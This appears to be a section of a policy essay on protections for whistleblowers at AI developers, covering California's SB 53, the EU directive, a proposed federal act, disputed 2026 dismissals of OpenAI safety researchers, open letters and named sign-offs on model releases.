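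If reporting a breach carries a 20% risk of losing $2 million in shares, the employee's expected loss is $400,000, while almost all the benefit goes to other people. Confidentiality terms add the risk of a lawsuit, since an employee can hardly describe an undisclosed test result without revealing company information. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a reputation for leaking could end a career. If 20 colleagues know about the same breach, each can hope that another will report it, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

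### Who reveals corporate fraud?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to see who revealed them. According to an earlier version of the paper (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), employees revealed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, the media 14%, auditors 14% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 6%. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards.

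Employees are therefore the largest single source, but they revealed only 19% of the frauds. Most large frauds probably require several employees to know about them, so this share suggests that staff often keep quiet, although an outsider may sometimes have revealed the fraud first. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody revealed.

In a passage that the blog hicksian (2008) reproduces, the researchers describe a "paradox of whistle blowing". Employees have weak incentives to report fraud but often do, because they have the information. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have strong incentives but reveal fewer frauds. Business Ethics (2010) quotes the researchers' finding that employees generally seem to lose by speaking up, except where they can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

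Overseers of AI developers may depend on employees to report misconduct even more than investors do. Analysts and journalists can often find signs of financial fraud in published accounts, but a shortened safety test may leave no signs outside the company. But rewards would be harder to arrange. If California paid a whistleblower 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty, the reward would be $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose.

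### What the law protects

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives the most protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's rules for developers. They are protected if they have reasonable cause for their belief, even if it turns out to be wrong.

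Other employees can report violations under California's general whistleblower law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, neither that law nor SB 53 covers contractors or evaluation providers, although AI companies often use contractors to test their models. The institute adds that SB 53 does not explicitly protect people who go to the public, and that a report to a member of Congress may not count as a protected report to a "federal authority".

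The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through their work, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. Whistleblowers can report to the company or to the authorities, but the directive protects public disclosure only in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure by the authorities to act. It may give little practical help to an employee in San Francisco, because Californian law would normally govern her contract and any dispute over her dismissal.

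The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The main proposal, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover current and former employees and contractors. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in early November. Senators also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

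| | SB 53, with California's general law | EU directive and AI Act | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees, with wider rights for those who handle serious risks | Staff, contractors, former staff and some relatives | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Violations of law; for covered employees, also catastrophic dangers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Violations of federal law; failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could allow theft |
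| To whom | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers or staff who can investigate; other government bodies for violations of law | The company, national or EU authorities, and in limited cases the public | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, managers or staff who can act |
| Is a broken commitment enough? | Yes, if it was in a large developer's safety framework | Only if breaking it also appears to breach EU law | Only if it involves a violation of federal law or such a danger |

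Employees in California can supply this information with legal protection, because a large developer that does not follow its own published framework violates SB 53, even if no other law required the promised step. The act protects reports of such violations whether or not the risk is catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues write that it protects safety disclosures only when the risk reaches the catastrophic threshold, but that limit applies only to reports about danger. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an employee who reasonably read the framework as the Midas Project did could have told the Attorney General and kept her protection even if a court later agreed with OpenAI.

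A promise made outside the framework is harder to report. Suppose an employee learned that OpenAI had never intended to give evaluators the "employee-like access" that Altman spoke of in September. She would have to argue that he had made a materially misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, and the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

California's SB 53 is better suited to reports that a developer broke its own procedures, and the federal bill to reports that its safeguards don't work. SB 53 protects an employee who reports that the developer skipped a test promised in its framework, even if she knows the model is harmless. The federal bill would not. If a company instead follows a weak framework to the letter but releases a model that helps criminals launch cyberattacks on hospitals, the federal bill could protect an employee who reported that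 the company had ignored this danger. SB 53 probably would not, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes cyberattacks that people direct.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must send the employee monthly updates and, every quarter, share the reports with its officers and directors, except any the employee accuses. This gives the board a source of information other than management's briefings. The company may still work out who made a report, since the law does not prohibit it from trying.

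An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her because she rarely has access to the company's deliberations. The official fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so deterrence depends mostly on the threat of a lawsuit. The federal bill would add reinstatement and double back pay, and would stop employers from forcing such disputes into private arbitration, but it offers no reward for reporting.

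### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined it. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, traces the dismissals to a 1 September article about Astra's design. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry, and its security staff later asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

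Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then Redwood's chief scientist, and METR had contracted him to help with the Hugging Face logs. The investigators found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what it was. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

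Balesni and Korbak both say OpenAI cited their communication with outside organizations when it dismissed them. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak wrote that the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In his full post, carried by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

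Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she reported it at once when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

The two sides' accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of it. It also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers could have broken a rule about channels without leaking any secrets. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Balesni says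 he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal before sending it to him. It remains disputed whether secrets reached an outsider, whether the rules were as clear as OpenAI claims, and whether it would have treated less outspoken employees the same way. Neither side can use messages that have disappeared to settle the first question.

SB 53 would protect the researchers only in part, even if everything they say is true. The act does not list METR or Redwood among the recipients of protected reports. But Balesni says he also discussed his concerns about monitoring with a board member and a senior executive. That could count as a protected report if he had reasonable cause to think OpenAI's plans posed a catastrophic danger. A lawsuit on that basis could force OpenAI to show the evidence behind its decision.

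CNBC (2026) reports that Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups, and that Balesni wrote that they feared phone searches. These are second-hand accounts from people in a dispute with the company, but such fear would weaken outside evaluation. In the earlier example, ten private interviews had about a 65% chance of exposing a false answer. If half of the employees who would have spoken up stay silent, the chance drops to about 40%.

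The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to drop outside evaluators. It did not drop them, as the November pilots include METR and three other organisations. The researchers had asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with such groups. Anthropic has such a rule, under which employees are expected to share information with METR except in listed categories such as model designs. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, but Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. Published rules, and the company's treatment of the next employee who relies on them, would be better evidence of whether it agrees.

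### Is there safety in numbers?

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Those who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked for anonymous channels to boards, regulators and an independent organisation. SB 53 has since given covered employees an anonymous internal channel, but it does not protect reports to an independent organisation.

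*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. It had over 1,100 signatories at launch. Wang later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at the leading developers.

Each signatory is safer when more people sign. If companies were willing to dismiss five signatories as a warning (a hypothetical number), each person's risk of dismissal would be 38% with 13 signatories and less than 0.4% with 1,386. A company that dismissed hundreds of researchers would also damage itself, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023 when almost all the staff threatened to leave. Organisers face a higher risk, however, because a company can single them out. Wang had coined the term "pacing" before OpenAI dismissed her, although the company denies that the dismissal was connected with her views.

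This protection works for opinions, which thousands of people can share. If only six people know that a colleague cut short a particular test, a thousand other signatures won't hide that one of those six must have revealed it. People can also sign without knowing anything about a specific release. *Pacing the Frontier* is good evidence that many people inside the companies are worried about the speed of development. But outsiders can't use it to check whether OpenAI kept its commitments when it released Astra, for example, because it contains no test records or dates to compare with the system card.

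### Putting names on a release decision

A developer could also require employees to go on record before a release, so that the public depends less on employees choosing to speak out. A named sign-off would show who approved a step, when, and under which version of the safety framework. An outsider could compare the sign-off date with the release date and would know whom to question. If the head of testing had to sign for each promised test, a missing signature would give outsiders reason to ask whether that test was done.

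A signed approval can leave out employees' objections. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in 1986, Allan McDonald, a manager at the company that built its booster rockets, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. His superior signed instead. The shuttle broke up soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The signed recommendation showed who had approved the flight, but investigators learned from McDonald and his colleagues that engineers had objected.

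Recorded dissent would preserve such objections. An outsider reviewing an AI release could learn, for example, that two members of a safety group thought the safeguards were too weak, and what evidence they cited. Even without knowing who was right, she would know which evidence to examine. A unanimous record would reassure her only if members could disagree without harming their careers.

In a personal attestation, an individual vouches for a fact, such as that the system card includes every test on an agreed list. This helps because outsiders seldom know whether they have seen all the results. The attestation could still be false, but someone who faces a penalty for signing a false one has a reason to ask colleagues what is missing. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executives and chief financial officers of US public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and those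 who knowingly certify a false one can go to prison. SB 53 has no equivalent, since its penalties for false statements apply to the company.

The main objection is that people who expect to be held responsible will write less down. They may raise doubts by phone, send drafts through lawyers or use disappearing messages. Suppose that staff have serious doubts about half of all releases and record them 80% of the time. If a file contains no dissent, there is still a 17% chance that staff had serious doubts. If personal liability cuts the recording rate to 30%, that chance rises to 41%, so the same file is much weaker evidence that nobody had them.

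A company might also get a junior employee to sign for a decision that executives have already made. She would take the blame if the model caused harm, and she might lose her job if she refused to sign.

Careful design could reduce both problems. If every release used the same form, an overseer could spot a blank entry and treat it as a breach. Staff could attest only to facts they know firsthand, such as whether a test was completed, while the executive who approves the release attests that the model is safe enough. Penalties could apply to knowingly false statements but not to honest mistakes. Dissenting staff could be named to the board and an outside evaluator but not to the public. Some staff would still not put their doubts in writing, so an evaluator would need to talk to them as well as read the forms.
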